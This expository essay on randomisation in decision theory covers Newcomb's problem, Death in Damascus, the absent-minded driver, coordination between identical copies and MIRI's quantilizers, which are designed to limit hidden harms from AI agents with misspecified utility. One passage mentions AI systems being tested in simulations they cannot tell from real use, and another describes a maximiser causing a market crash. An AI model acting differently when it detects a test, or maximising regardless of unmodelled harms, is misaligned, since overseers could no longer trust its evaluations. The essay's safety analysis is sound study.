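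The comparison is persuasive only to someone who already accepts CDT. If the second goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes closed and can't predict the gadget, kickers who use it score half the time, and those who don't use it score 1% of the time. Lu accepts that CDT agents will do badly against Death if the story is coherent and they can't randomise for themselves. He blames the situation, as two-boxers do when told that one-boxers leave richer.

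### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Someone who can predict a CDT agent's choices could make a regular income from them, even if a bad result isn't always the agent's fault. The LessWrong page *Death in Damascus* adds a bet to the story. When the agent chooses a city, it can also buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if it survives. A simple CDT agent that gives Death equal chances of being in either city values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it. Once it has chosen a city, it realises that Death has probably foreseen the choice and that the ticket is almost worthless. The seller can then buy the ticket back for $0.01 and keep $0.99.

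The agent can't solve the problem by noticing its first impulse and thinking again, because neither city remains best after the agent has settled on it. If the agent chooses by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, the ticket really is worth $5.50. The agent then has no reason to sell it back for a cent, and the seller loses an average of $4.50.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer devised a scheme in 2021 that needs only one purchase. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

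The buyer can't take both boxes, so the seller must have put $3 in at least one. The probabilities of each box containing $3 therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least 1/2. Under CDT, that box has an expected value of at least $1.50, so the buyer buys it. But the box the buyer chooses contains $3 only when the seller has predicted wrongly, which happens a quarter of the time, so the buyer pays $1 for an average of $0.75.

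The result reverses if the buyer chooses by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. If she knows about the toss but has to guess its outcome, she is wrong half the time. The buyer then receives $1.50 on average, for a profit of $0.50. The seller could protect herself by leaving both boxes empty for anyone she predicts will toss a coin, in which case such a buyer should keep the dollar.

The CDT agent still has no reason to use the coin. If it thinks one box is more likely to be full, it prefers that box, and if it thinks they are equally likely, it expects the same from the coin as from either box. A one-cent charge would therefore be enough to make it refuse the coin, although using the coin would leave it $0.75 better off on average. An EDT agent without a coin declines the offer, since it expects to lose $0.25 on whichever box it buys.

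### Choosing a policy

Several philosophers respond to such cases by changing what the agent evaluates. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) propose functional decision theory, in which an agent considers which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. The journal version bases the theory on "subjunctive dependence". If two systems compute the same function, the agent reasons as if both would have given the same result, whatever it was, even though neither causes the other.

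If Death predicts the woman's choice by working out the same function she uses, he will be in Aleppo if the function outputs "Aleppo" and in Damascus if it outputs "Damascus". If it outputs "toss the coin", Death can predict that she will toss it but can't work out the result from the function. Only this output gives her an even chance of avoiding him, so by this rule she should pay any fee below 5 if Death's other predictions are perfect. She has no reason to back out at the last moment to save the fee, because Death would have foreseen a function that tells her to do that.

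This amounts to choosing the mixture with the highest W(δ). EDT gives the same ranking if the agent can choose a mixture as a single act and then has to follow it. The two approaches can differ when the agent learns something partway through and can reconsider, as in one version of Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem with a coin

A participant might decide to take one box with probability p and both boxes otherwise. What this is worth depends on what the predictor does about people who randomise, and the usual statement of the problem doesn't settle that. If f(p) is the probability that he fills the opaque box, her policy is worth

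W(p) = 1,000,000 f(p) + 1,000(1 − p)

Nozick dealt with coins in the first endnote of his paper by stipulating that the opaque box is empty for anyone who randomises. Neal considers this an arbitrary restriction, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. There are several other rules the predictor might follow:

| Predictor's rule | f(p) | Best p | Value |
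|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the box empty for anyone who randomises | 1 if p = 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Fill it with probability p | p | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Fill it if p is at least 1/2 | 1 if p ≥ 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | $1,000,500 |
| Fill it if most of three independent simulations take one box | 3p² − 2p³ | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 |

Neal attributes the second rule to Scott Aaronson. Under this rule W(p) is 1,000 + 999,000p, the weighted average of the values of one-boxing and two-boxing. The probability of the state depends on the mixture, but randomising still gains nothing, as when the cook tossed a coin to decide whether to open the oven. EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, as in the original problem, although the predictor can be as inaccurate as a coin toss when p is 1/2.

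The same rule would make a coin valuable in Death in Damascus. If Death goes to Aleppo with the same probability p as the woman, independently of her coin, she survives with probability 2p(1 − p). That is again 0 if she simply picks a city and 1/2 if she tosses a fair coin. Her survival depends on whether she and Death go to different cities, so it depends on her act and Death's location together. In Newcomb's problem, the $1 million depends only on the prediction and the $1,000 only on the act, so the two payoffs can be averaged separately.

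Under the third rule, a participant does best by taking one box with the lowest probability p at which the predictor still fills the opaque box, which is one half. If she decides by tossing a fair coin, she gets $1 million for certain and the extra $1,000 half the time. Raising p would only reduce her chance of the extra $1,000, and she would lose the million if p were any lower.

However, she has to be able to stick to the coin's result. Once she has decided on a half-half policy, she knows that the opaque box is full. If the coin then lands on one-boxing, taking both boxes would still bring her another $1,000. Her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so taking both is better according to EDT as well as CDT. But a predictor who foresaw this would have put her true p at 0 and left the box empty. Only an agent that follows through on its policy gets the $1,000,500.

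Neal uses a similar observation to show that randomising can change the kind of problem this is. Suppose half of all participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart will be right 80% of the time. But a participant who has chosen a probability of 0.8 already knows that the predictor has predicted one box, so the prediction is certain to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes two. The 80% figure is still correct before her coin lands, but EDT can no longer use it as the probability of a correct prediction given each act.

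### Unreliable simulations

Neal argues that ordinary statistics could never predict people with nearly perfect accuracy. A participant's choice might depend on whether she recalls some memory, or whether her pencil breaks mid-calculation. A predictor who is right 99.99% of the time would have to simulate her thoughts in detail. If a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious, as Neal assumes, the participant can't tell whether she is real or simulated.

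This changes CDT's recommendation. If the predictor runs one simulation, she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real box. Assuming that she cares about the real participant in either case, the expected gain from taking one box is

½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = $499,500

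CDT therefore recommends one box. Neal thinks it rightly recommends both when the prediction comes from statistics about people like her.

Neal next supposes that the predictor can't measure the participant's brain perfectly, so it runs three simulations, each with its own random elements, and predicts the majority choice. He sets aside differences in how the simulated people reason. He considers only participants who deliberately randomise, and assumes that the real one and all three simulated ones use the same probability p and make independent draws.

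At least two of the three simulated participants take one box with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. Setting the slope of W(p) to zero gives

p(1 − p) = 1/6,000

The larger solution is p ≈ 0.999833, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. On average, this gains about 17 cents from the transparent box and loses about 8 cents from the opaque one. The loss is small because a single simulated two-boxer doesn't change the majority, and two at once are very rare. The net gain over always taking one box is about 8 cents.

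Neal also checks whether the policy makes sense to a participant who doesn't know which of the four she is. She is real with probability 1/4, and one-boxing then costs her $1,000. Otherwise she is simulated, and her choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected advantage of taking one box is

−¼ × 1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

This is zero at the same value of p. Taking both boxes would look better to her at a slightly higher p, and taking one box would look better at a slightly lower p. She therefore has no reason to regret either result of her draw. Unlike the woman who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, she has found a mixture that both EDT and CDT accept and that gives the best average result.

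Neal regards the 8 cents as enough to refute the idea that a real participant and her simulations must always make the same choice. The gain is small because the majority of three simulations is still quite sensitive to occasional two-boxing. With five simulations, the same calculation gives a gain of about $3.87 for a participant who takes both boxes about once in 172 times. As the number of simulations increases, the majority more reliably indicates whether p is above 1/2, and the gain approaches the $500 available under the third rule in the table. With a single simulation, f(p) is p and randomising gains nothing.

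### Can the predictor copy the coin?

These gains can disappear if the predictor has access to the agent's random draws. Suppose the three simulations and the real participant all receive the same draw. The box is then full exactly when the participant takes one box, and her policy is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so she should never take both. If the simulations share one draw and the real participant has another, f(p) = p and her policy is worth the same amount. The 8-cent gain requires only that the three simulations draw independently of one another. The real participant could share a draw with one of them, because the two parts of her payoff are averaged separately.

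Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a simplified version of the sale of boxes. A program can take a safe option worth 1/2, or a risky option that pays 1 if the program, run on this same problem, takes the safe one, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic program that takes the risky option always gets 0, when the safe one would have paid 1/2. If it takes the safe option, the risky one is worth 1. It therefore can't both know what each option is worth and choose the better one.

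Now let the program take the risky option with probability p. If the test run makes its own independent draw, the expected payoff is

(1 − p) × ½ + p(1 − p)

The best p is 1/4, which gives an expected payoff of 9/16. If the test run uses the same random bits as the real one, the risky option always yields 0 and the program can't do better than 1/2. Independent draws therefore add 1/16 for an agent that chooses the best policy, but they don't help a CDT agent. When p is 1/4, the risky option is worth 3/4 and the safe one 1/2, so the CDT agent becomes more inclined to take the risk until the two are tied at p = 1/2, where its expected payoff is back to 1/2.

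Oesterheld and colleagues' own solution doesn't rely on a coin. Their agents face a long series of decisions and learn which recommendations yield their predicted rewards. An agent must keep testing any recommendation whose predicted reward is higher than the agent currently expects, and on average it must not expect more than it gets. The prediction in "Take the safe option and get 1/2" is always correct, so the agent eventually expects at least 1/2 in every round. A deterministic agent can earn that much only by taking the safe option almost every time.

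How hard it is to keep the draws separate depends on who is predicting whom. Neal points out that a predictor who simulates a participant's thoughts also has to simulate the room she is in, perhaps including any coin she tosses there. She might instead take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number, but a copy of her would get the same sum, just as it would get the same digit of pi. If the participant is artificial and runs on an ordinary digital computer with no outside input, the predictor could copy it and its surroundings exactly and predict its choice perfectly.

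Human participants might be harder to copy. According to quantum theory, nobody can copy a physical state perfectly without disturbing it, but Neal says nobody knows whether human choices depend on details that fine. Even a perfect copy of the participant's brain wouldn't help a predictor who had no access to her source of randomness.

The woman in Damascus needs a source that Death can't predict, but it doesn't have to be truly random. Like the hidden card in poker, a number printed years ago and sealed in an envelope would serve her as well as the merchant's coin, as long as Death has never seen the number and can't work it out. A CDT agent would still refuse to pay for the envelope.

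## Forgetful agents and identical copies

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe an absent-minded driver who does strictly better with a random device than with any fixed choice, even though nobody is trying to predict him and he is sure of every payoff. He is planning his drive home before he sets out. Home, which he values at 4, is off the second exit of the highway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, which he values at 0, and if he passes both exits he will have to spend the night in a motel, which he values at 1. The two junctions look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

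The driver has only two fixed choices, because he will do the same thing at both junctions. Exiting is worth 0 and continuing is worth 1. Tossing a coin in the bar doesn't help. If the coin lands on "exit" with probability x and he follows the result at both junctions, his expected payoff is 1 − x, which is never more than 1.

Suppose instead that he makes a fresh draw at each junction and exits with probability x. He gets home if he continues and then exits, and reaches the motel if he continues twice, so his expected payoff is

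4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 2x − 3x²

A fair coin gives him an expected payoff of 1.25. The best value of x is 1/3, which gives him 4/3. He then ends up in the dangerous area 3 times in 9, at home 2 times in 9 and at the motel 4 times in 9.

This is consistent with the arithmetic of the proof. Drawing afresh at each junction has the same effect as a mixture of four plans, one for each combination of acts at the two junctions. One of those plans, "continue, then exit", is worth 4, which is at least as much as the mixture. But he can't carry out that plan because he won't know which junction he has reached, so the proof's premise that the agent can carry out any fixed plan is false in his case.

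The gain also depends on the payoffs. If the motel were worth 2 or more, he would do best to continue every time.

### Signals that differ

Signs that distinguish the junctions would help the driver more than independent draws. Suppose he knows that one junction has a red sign and the other a green one, but has no idea which comes first. If he exits at the red sign, he gets home whenever the green sign comes first, so his expected payoff is 2. Adding a coin toss to this rule can't improve it. If the signs numbered the junctions, he would always get home.

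| What he has at each junction | Best rule | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Continue | 1 |
| The result of one coin tossed in the bar | Continue, whatever the coin shows | 1 |
| A fresh draw | Exit with probability 1/3 | 4/3 |
| A red sign at one junction and a green one at the other, in unknown order | Exit at red | 2 |
| The number of the junction | Exit at the second | 4 |

He needs to do different things at the two junctions. A coin tossed in advance makes him do the same thing at both, and separate coins make him do different things only some of the time. The coloured signs ensure that he always does different things, but half the time he does them in the wrong order.

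The two best rows don't involve chance, and a payoff of 4/3 doesn't require it either. If the driver's car has a clock, he could exit whenever the second hand is in the first third of the dial. This works as well as rolling a die, provided the time between the junctions varies enough to make the two readings unrelated. If he can also read the minutes and knows how long the drive takes, he can work out which junction he is at and get 4. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such aids by assumption because they want to study what forgetting does when the agent can't prevent it.

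### Forgetting that doesn't call for a coin

Most forgetting gives an agent no reason to randomise. Suppose a woman puts her keys in one of two drawers in the morning, and by the evening has forgotten which and has time to open only one. She always finds them if she always uses the left drawer, but only half the time if she tosses a coin in the morning and another in the evening. Although she forgets which drawer she used, she can still tell morning from evening, so she can have a separate instruction for each.

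Piccione and Rubinstein use "absentmindedness" for the driver's more specific problem, that he can meet the same situation twice on one journey and be unable to tell the two occasions apart. Following a 1957 result by John Isbell, they prove that an agent who is not absentminded in this sense always has a fixed plan at least as good as any randomised one.

The proof proceeds one situation at a time. If no path passes through a situation twice, each path's probability contains at most one factor for the agent's choice there. With everything else unchanged, the expected payoff is therefore a weighted average of the expected payoffs from the available acts, and the agent loses nothing by switching to the best act. Repeating this for every situation turns a randomised plan into a fixed one that is at least as good.

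The driver's choice counts twice on the way to the motel, so his formula contains x² and the average argument fails. The best x can then be between 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove the converse result that, for any problem with absentmindedness, there are payoffs that make randomising strictly better. One such set of payoffs gives 1 to a path on which the agent does two different things in the same situation, and 0 to every other path. A randomised plan will sometimes follow that path, which no fixed plan can do.

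Icard's driver, who forgets how many of the 35 stop signs he has already passed, is absent-minded in this sense. A driver who sees a red sign and then a green one isn't absent-minded, so by the theorem a fixed rule is best for him.

### Second thoughts at the junction

The example became famous because the driver seems to have a reason to change his plan without learning anything unexpected. Suppose he has no random device and decides in the bar to continue at both junctions. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He expected only 1 from his plan, so he wants to change it. But if he reasons this way at every junction, he would have exited at the first, so he must still be there. Exiting there is worth 0, so he should continue after all.

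Randomising doesn't remove the puzzle. Suppose he plans to exit with probability 1/3. He is certain to reach the first junction and reaches the second 2/3 of the time, so when he finds himself at a junction, he assigns probability 3/5 to its being the first. His expected payoff is then 8/5 if he keeps to his plan, but seems to be 9/5 if he raises the probability of exiting to 2/3, both here and at any later junction. But a driver who exits with probability 2/3 from the start expects only 1, so revising the plan would lose him everything he gained by randomising. The only plan he would never want to revise in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when calculated in the bar.

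Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is "no paradox or inconsistency". On their view, the driver controls only what he does at the junction where he is, and has to take his behaviour at the other one as given. If he exits with probability 1/3 at the other junction, his options now are worth

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

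Exiting and continuing are tied, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and his coauthors say that, in general, the best decision at the planning stage is also the best at the time of action. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* likewise calls the danger of abandoning the plan "only apparent". Both fixed plans fail this test, because whichever action he expects to take at the other junction, the opposite action looks better here.

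In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein answer that this is a reasonable way to model the driver but not the only one. Since he will think the same way at both junctions, they ask why he should regard a change of mind now as a one-off, when he will soon face, or has already faced, exactly the same circumstances. They also doubt that an agent can always get a random device, and think the puzzle is strongest without one.

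Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a proposal by Itzhak Gilboa to treat the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to be at the first junction. If both agents must behave alike, each exits with probability 1/3. But the agents are also in equilibrium if one always exits and the other always continues, which gives an expected payoff of 2. They object that the original driver can't achieve this because he can't tell which agent he is; with the coloured signs, he could.

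The disagreement hardly affects whether he should randomise, but it does affect when he would pay for a die. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the plan made in the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior", and Aumann and his coauthors reach the same plan by different reasoning. In the bar he would pay up to 1/3 for a die. By Aumann's accounting, he has no reason at the junction to pay anything to roll it, because exiting or continuing outright looks just as good. He resembles the CDT agent who refuses to pay for a coin when facing Death.

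LessWrong's *Absent-minded driver dilemma* points out that the driver's two decisions are correlated because of his imperfect memory, without an outside predictor such as Death. The dispute is still partly about causal and evidential decision theory, and partly about what he should believe when he reaches a junction.

The question about belief is better known from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. "Thirders" say she should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, because only one in three awakenings follows heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she learns nothing about the coin by waking. The driver who gives the first junction a probability of 3/5 is reasoning like a thirder. A halfer would divide the probability of each journey equally among the junctions on it, which gives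 the first junction a probability of 2/3.

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argued that halfers face no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein think that the puzzle survives under either belief and that halfers can lose money. Suppose a coin decides whether a road has one junction (heads) or two (tails), and at each junction someone offers the driver a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A halfer who considers only the current bet will accept. He then wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half. A halfer who takes his acceptance as evidence that he accepts at every junction will count the loss as $2 and refuse.

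This suggests that beliefs and decision theories have to match. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) pairs CDT with thirder beliefs and EDT with halfer beliefs. Under either pairing, an agent with the best possible plan never sees a reason to depart from it. According to *Lost memories and useless coins*, all four combinations give different solutions in the driver's case. Plan and action can also disagree if the driver's knowledge is lopsided, for example if he would recognise the first junction but could mistake the second for it. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* gives a counterexample of this general type and shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

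### Finding the best plan

A computer can quickly find the best plan for an agent that remembers everything. Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard when the agent forgets. Computer scientists know of no fast method for NP-hard problems and doubt that there is one. A forgetful agent's expected payoff is always a polynomial in its probabilities, like the driver's 1 + 2x − 3x², and any such polynomial is the expected payoff of some forgetful agent. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial over sets of probabilities, which is NP-hard.

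Finding the best strategy can be hard even for agents who don't need to randomise. One proof uses logic puzzles with many short clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A clause is picked at random, and the agent labels each of the three letters in it true or false, one at a time, without remembering the clause or its earlier answers. It scores 1 if its answers satisfy the clause. The same question never comes up twice in a round, so the agent isn't absent-minded and some fixed list of answers is best. But the agent can be sure of scoring 1 only if some list satisfies every clause at once. Deciding whether such a list exists is a standard NP-hard problem, and tossing a coin doesn't make it easier.

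Because the best plan is hard to find, Tewolde and colleagues also consider plans that give the agent no reason to change. Some of these are poor. In one example, an agent acts at two moments that it can't tell apart. It gets 5 if it plays L and then R, provided it also makes the right move afterwards, and it gets nothing if it plays C. A CDT agent that always plays C has no reason to stop, because one departure from C is never enough to win the 5. If it chose between L and R with a fair coin each time, its expected payoff would be 5/4. An EDT agent would switch to the coin, because it would expect to have switched at both moments.

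In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on 61 problems of this kind. Some represent AI systems being tested in simulations that they must not be able to distinguish from real use, and others represent systems that have to delete private information. One introductory example is a longer version of the driver's road, where the driver gets 10 for exiting at the third junction, 1 for passing all three and 0 for exiting earlier. The best plan is to continue with probability 20/27 at each junction, which is worth about 1.83 on average, while the best fixed choice, always continuing, is worth 1.

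Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best answer when it finishes, failed on all but tiny problems. The other algorithms searched only for plans that a CDT agent would have no reason to change. The fastest were versions of regret matching, which keeps a running total for each act of how much better it would have done than the current plan. Acts with positive totals then get probabilities in proportion to those totals. These versions often reached a solution orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent, the usual method, and their solutions were at least as good. A plan that a CDT agent has no reason to change may still be a poor one, as in the example of the agent that always plays C.

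### A memory with two states

Any machine with a small memory will be absent-minded if it runs for long enough, however careful it is. Icard illustrates this with a result that Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover proved in the early 1970s.

A machine watches repeated tosses of a coin. The coin is equally likely to be type 1, which lands heads 99% of the time, or type 2, which lands heads 90% of the time. After each toss, the machine must guess the type. Its only memory is its current guess, so it has two states.

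For runs of around 100 or 200 tosses, the best deterministic machine starts by guessing type 1, switches to type 2 when it first sees tails, and never switches back. After n tosses, its probability of being right is

½ × 0.99ⁿ + ½ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This is 68% after 100 tosses and 57% after 200, and approaches 50% as n increases, because even a type 1 coin will eventually land tails. A machine that guesses type 1 after heads and type 2 after tails is right 54.5% of the time however long it runs. No other deterministic two-state machine does better in the long run.

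Hellman and Cover's machine also switches to type 2 when the coin lands tails. But when it is guessing type 2 and the coin lands heads, it switches back with probability of about 0.034. If the coin is type 1, the machine leaves the right guess on 1% of tosses and returns to it on about 3.3%, so it spends 3.3/(3.3 + 1), or about 77%, of its time on the right guess. If the coin is type 2, the machine moves to the right guess on 10% of tosses and leaves it on about 3%, which again gives 77%.

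Randomising isn't always an advantage here. After 25 tosses, the deterministic machine is right about 85% of the time and the randomised one about 80%, though the randomised machine does better in the long run.

Seeing heads while guessing type 2 is this machine's version of reaching a junction. It happens repeatedly in a single run, and the machine can't tell the fifth time from the fiftieth. It would do better to go back to type 1 only after a long streak of heads, but it can't count them. A fixed rule must switch back either at the first heads or never. If the machine instead has a small random chance of switching each time it sees heads, it waits for about 30 heads on average.

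Like the driver, the machine doesn't need physical randomness. It could switch back when it sees heads while the second hand of a clock is on either of two chosen marks. The hand is on one of those marks with probability 2/60, or about 0.033, as long as the tosses aren't synchronised with the clock. More memory would work even better. With ten extra bits, the machine could count the tails in the first 100 tosses, guess type 1 if there were three or fewer, and be right about 99% of the time.

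Icard concludes that even an ideal reasoner designing a machine with limited memory would sometimes want it to randomise. This rationale holds even without opponents or any difficulty in choosing a prior, but it requires the memory to have a fixed size. Most researchers believe that randomness gives no such advantage on standard yes-or-no problems if the memory can grow, even slowly, with the length of the input.

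Another of his examples belongs with the worst-case arguments. A restaurant owner wants to know how many different people visited this year, but can't keep a list. She can randomly choose a function that assigns each customer a number between 0 and 1, and remember only the smallest number so far. If it is 0.001, she has probably had about 1,000 different customers. No deterministic method with so little memory is accurate for every possible sequence of customers. She draws the function once, in advance, rather than drawing a new number at each visit, because a returning customer must get the same number again. An owner with a prior over sequences of customers would therefore do as well on average with some fixed function.

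Pigeons may randomise for lack of memory too. In a 1993 experiment that Icard describes, Armando Machado rewarded pigeons for pecking two keys so that every sequence of a given length came up equally often. The pigeons learned to alternate between left and right for sequences of length one, and to repeat LLRR for length two. For length three, none found the shortest perfect pattern, LLLRLRRR, and almost all ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from coin tossing. Icard adds that the longer pattern is also harder to discover, so memory may not be the whole explanation.

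### Two copies and two doors

Identical copies acting at the same time can't coordinate with each other, just as the driver can't coordinate with himself at another time. Suppose two computers run the same program in two rooms that look alike. Each must pick door A or door B without communicating with the other. Together they score 1 if they pick different doors and 0 otherwise.

Any fixed rule scores 0, because both copies follow it. Tossing a coin and storing the result before copying the program also scores 0. If each copy makes its own draw and picks A with probability x, their choices differ with probability 2x(1 − x), which is at most 1/2. If the two computers are tagged 1 and 2, the rule "1 takes A, 2 takes B" scores 1 every time.

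Separate coins become much less useful as the number of copies grows. Three copies that choose at random among three doors all pick different ones with probability 2/9. With ten copies and ten doors, the probability falls to about 1 in 2,800, while tags still work every time.

If the copies can exchange messages, they can use random numbers as the tags. Each copy draws a long random number and sends it to the other, and the copy with the higher number takes A. This fails only if the numbers are equal. Factory serial numbers would also work, with no risk of a tie.

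Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a company that puts a recommendation program on many people's phones, which then can't communicate with the company for a day. The company wants to learn which content people like. If every phone follows the same fixed rule, every user sees the same content and the company learns little, so Tewolde and colleagues recommend that each phone choose at random. But if the program can read the phone's serial number, a fixed rule could show one item on phones with even numbers and another on phones with odd ones. This would probably divide the phones more evenly than random choice would. Random choice is needed only if the program has no access to anything that differs between phones.

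The same applies to the simulated participants in Newcomb's problem, who gained from randomising only because they couldn't tell which of them was real.

### Can a seeded generator help?

A pseudorandom generator has an internal state, which starts from the seed and changes with each number produced. Whether the generator can replace the driver's die depends on what happens to that state between the junctions.

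Suppose the driver takes a generator with him, and it keeps its state from the first junction to the second. That state records whether the generator has been used, which the driver can't remember. In the bar, he could choose a seed whose first number means "continue" and whose second means "exit". He would then get home every time, without having to understand the numbers or know where he is. If he has to use a seed that someone else picks at random, his best expected payoff is about 4/3, compared with 4 when he chooses the seed himself.

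Now suppose he forgets the generator's state along with everything else, and restarts it from the same seed at each junction. He gets the same number both times, so the generator is no better than the coin he tossed in the bar, and his expected payoff is at most 1.

A pseudorandom generator on a small machine raises the same question about what counts as memory. Hellman and Cover's machine has only two states, but a common type of generator needs at least 32 bits to store its state. A designer who can spare those bits would do better to use ten of them to count tails.

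A generator that is copied along with its seed is useless, since both copies will pick the same door. If the seeds are different and unrelated, the copies score 1/2, as they do with separate coins. But whoever hands out the seeds could give one copy an even seed and the other an odd one, and tell both to take A if their seed is even and B if it is odd. The seeds then serve only to tell the copies apart, and neither copy needs to run the generator.

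Programmers often reseed a generator with a value from outside the program, such as the time or the noise in a sensor. This can help the driver if the value differs between occasions, or the copies if it differs between rooms. Two runs of the generator that start from the same state and receive the same input produce the same output.

Two copies could in principle be alike in everything that affects them, including their clocks, seeds and surroundings. If the laws governing them were also deterministic, they would always pick the same door, whatever program they ran. Only a truly random process could make them pick different doors. Quantum measurements are the obvious candidates, and physicists can also add them to the driver's problem.

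## Quantilizers: agents built to sample

The traveller whose employer forbids her to book the fast flight with a probability above 1/2 does best by tossing a fair coin. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a similar limit for artificial agents whose utility function leaves out something the designers care about. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an expected-utility maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, picks a plan at random from the best-scoring part of a distribution that the designers trust.

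The designers supply a base distribution γ over actions, an estimate U of each action's utility, and a fraction q. The base might say how likely a person is to take each action. The agent ranks the actions by U and works down from the top, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches q. It discards everything below that point and draws one of the remaining actions with probability

Q(a) = γ(a) / q

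Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1. If an action straddles the cut-off, the agent keeps only as much of its base probability as fits. Here is an invented trading problem with q = 0.1:

| Plan | Base probability | Estimated profit | Part kept | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner the market in one share | 0.02 | 90 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Trade on a new forecast | 0.05 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
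| Buy undervalued companies | 0.13 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Hold an index fund | 0.80 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The average estimated profit is 15.7 for a trader who draws from the base, 47 for the quantilizer and 90 for a maximiser. If q is 1, the quantilizer draws from the base unchanged. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximiser over the actions the base includes.

### The cost bound

Suppose cornering the market would cause a crash that costs 1,000, and the estimate omits this cost. The expected cost is then 20 for the base, 200 for the quantilizer and 1,000 for the maximiser.

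The quantilizer's expected cost is ten times the base's, and no other hidden cost could make the ratio worse. A quantilizer never gives an action more than 1/q times its base probability. So for any cost function c that is never negative,

Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ γ(a) c(a)

The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful, or why. They only need to believe that the base distribution has low expected harm, and choose a q that keeps 1/q times that expected harm tolerable.

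The bound isn't much help if ordinary actions have large hidden effects in both directions. Suppose half the actions in the base do 1,000 of unforeseen good and the other half do 1,000 of unforeseen harm, so the effects average to zero. If the harmful actions happen to have the best scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may pick only from those and do 1,000 of harm every time. Counting only the harm, the base averages 500, so the bound on the quantilizer's expected harm is 500 / 0.01 = 50,000. MIRI lists this among the conditions in which quantilizers behave poorly.

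### The best choice under a cap

Anyone who wants the bound to hold for every non-negative cost function has to cap the probability of every action. To see this, take a cost of 1 for some action a and 0 for all the others. The expected cost is then just the probability of a, so the bound requires that probability to be at most γ(a)/q. The designers' problem becomes

maximise Σₐ P(a) U(a), subject to P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every a

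The solution is to give the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. Under any other permitted distribution, some action is below its cap while a lower-ranked one has positive probability, and moving probability from the lower to the higher never reduces the expected score. Taylor proved that this is optimal, and Ryan Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, adds that varying q gives the best available trade-offs between estimated utility and guaranteed loss.

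A fixed choice gives one action a probability of 1, so the cap permits it only if the base gives that action a probability of at least q. In the trading problem, this excludes the two most profitable plans. The best permitted fixed choice is to buy undervalued companies, for an estimated profit of 30, while the quantilizer's mixture is worth 47. The proof that a fixed choice is enough doesn't apply here, because it requires that the agent be free to choose any ingredient of the mixture outright, and the cap prevents this. The mixture is still worth less than its best ingredient, the forbidden plan to corner the market.

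### One costly action in a thousand

The case for sampling therefore depends on the case for the cap. Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions, all equally likely under the base distribution. It estimates the utility of the best action at 1,000, the next at 999, and so on down to 1. One of these actions, and the agent doesn't know which, would also reduce utility by 1,000, which the estimates leave out.

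Drawing from the base distribution has an expected cost of 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top ten actions, so its expected cost is 100 if the costly action is one of them and 0 otherwise. A maximiser takes the top action, so its cost is 1,000 if that is the costly one and 0 otherwise.

The table gives the estimated utility minus the hidden cost. The last two columns are for an agent with a prior over which action is costly. A uniform prior makes all 1,000 actions equally likely to be the costly one. A suspicious prior gives the top action a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest equally among the others, because an error in the estimate may have put that action at the top.

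| Option | Worst case | Uniform prior | Suspicious prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the base | 499.5 | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.01 | 895.5 | 994.5 | 945.0 |
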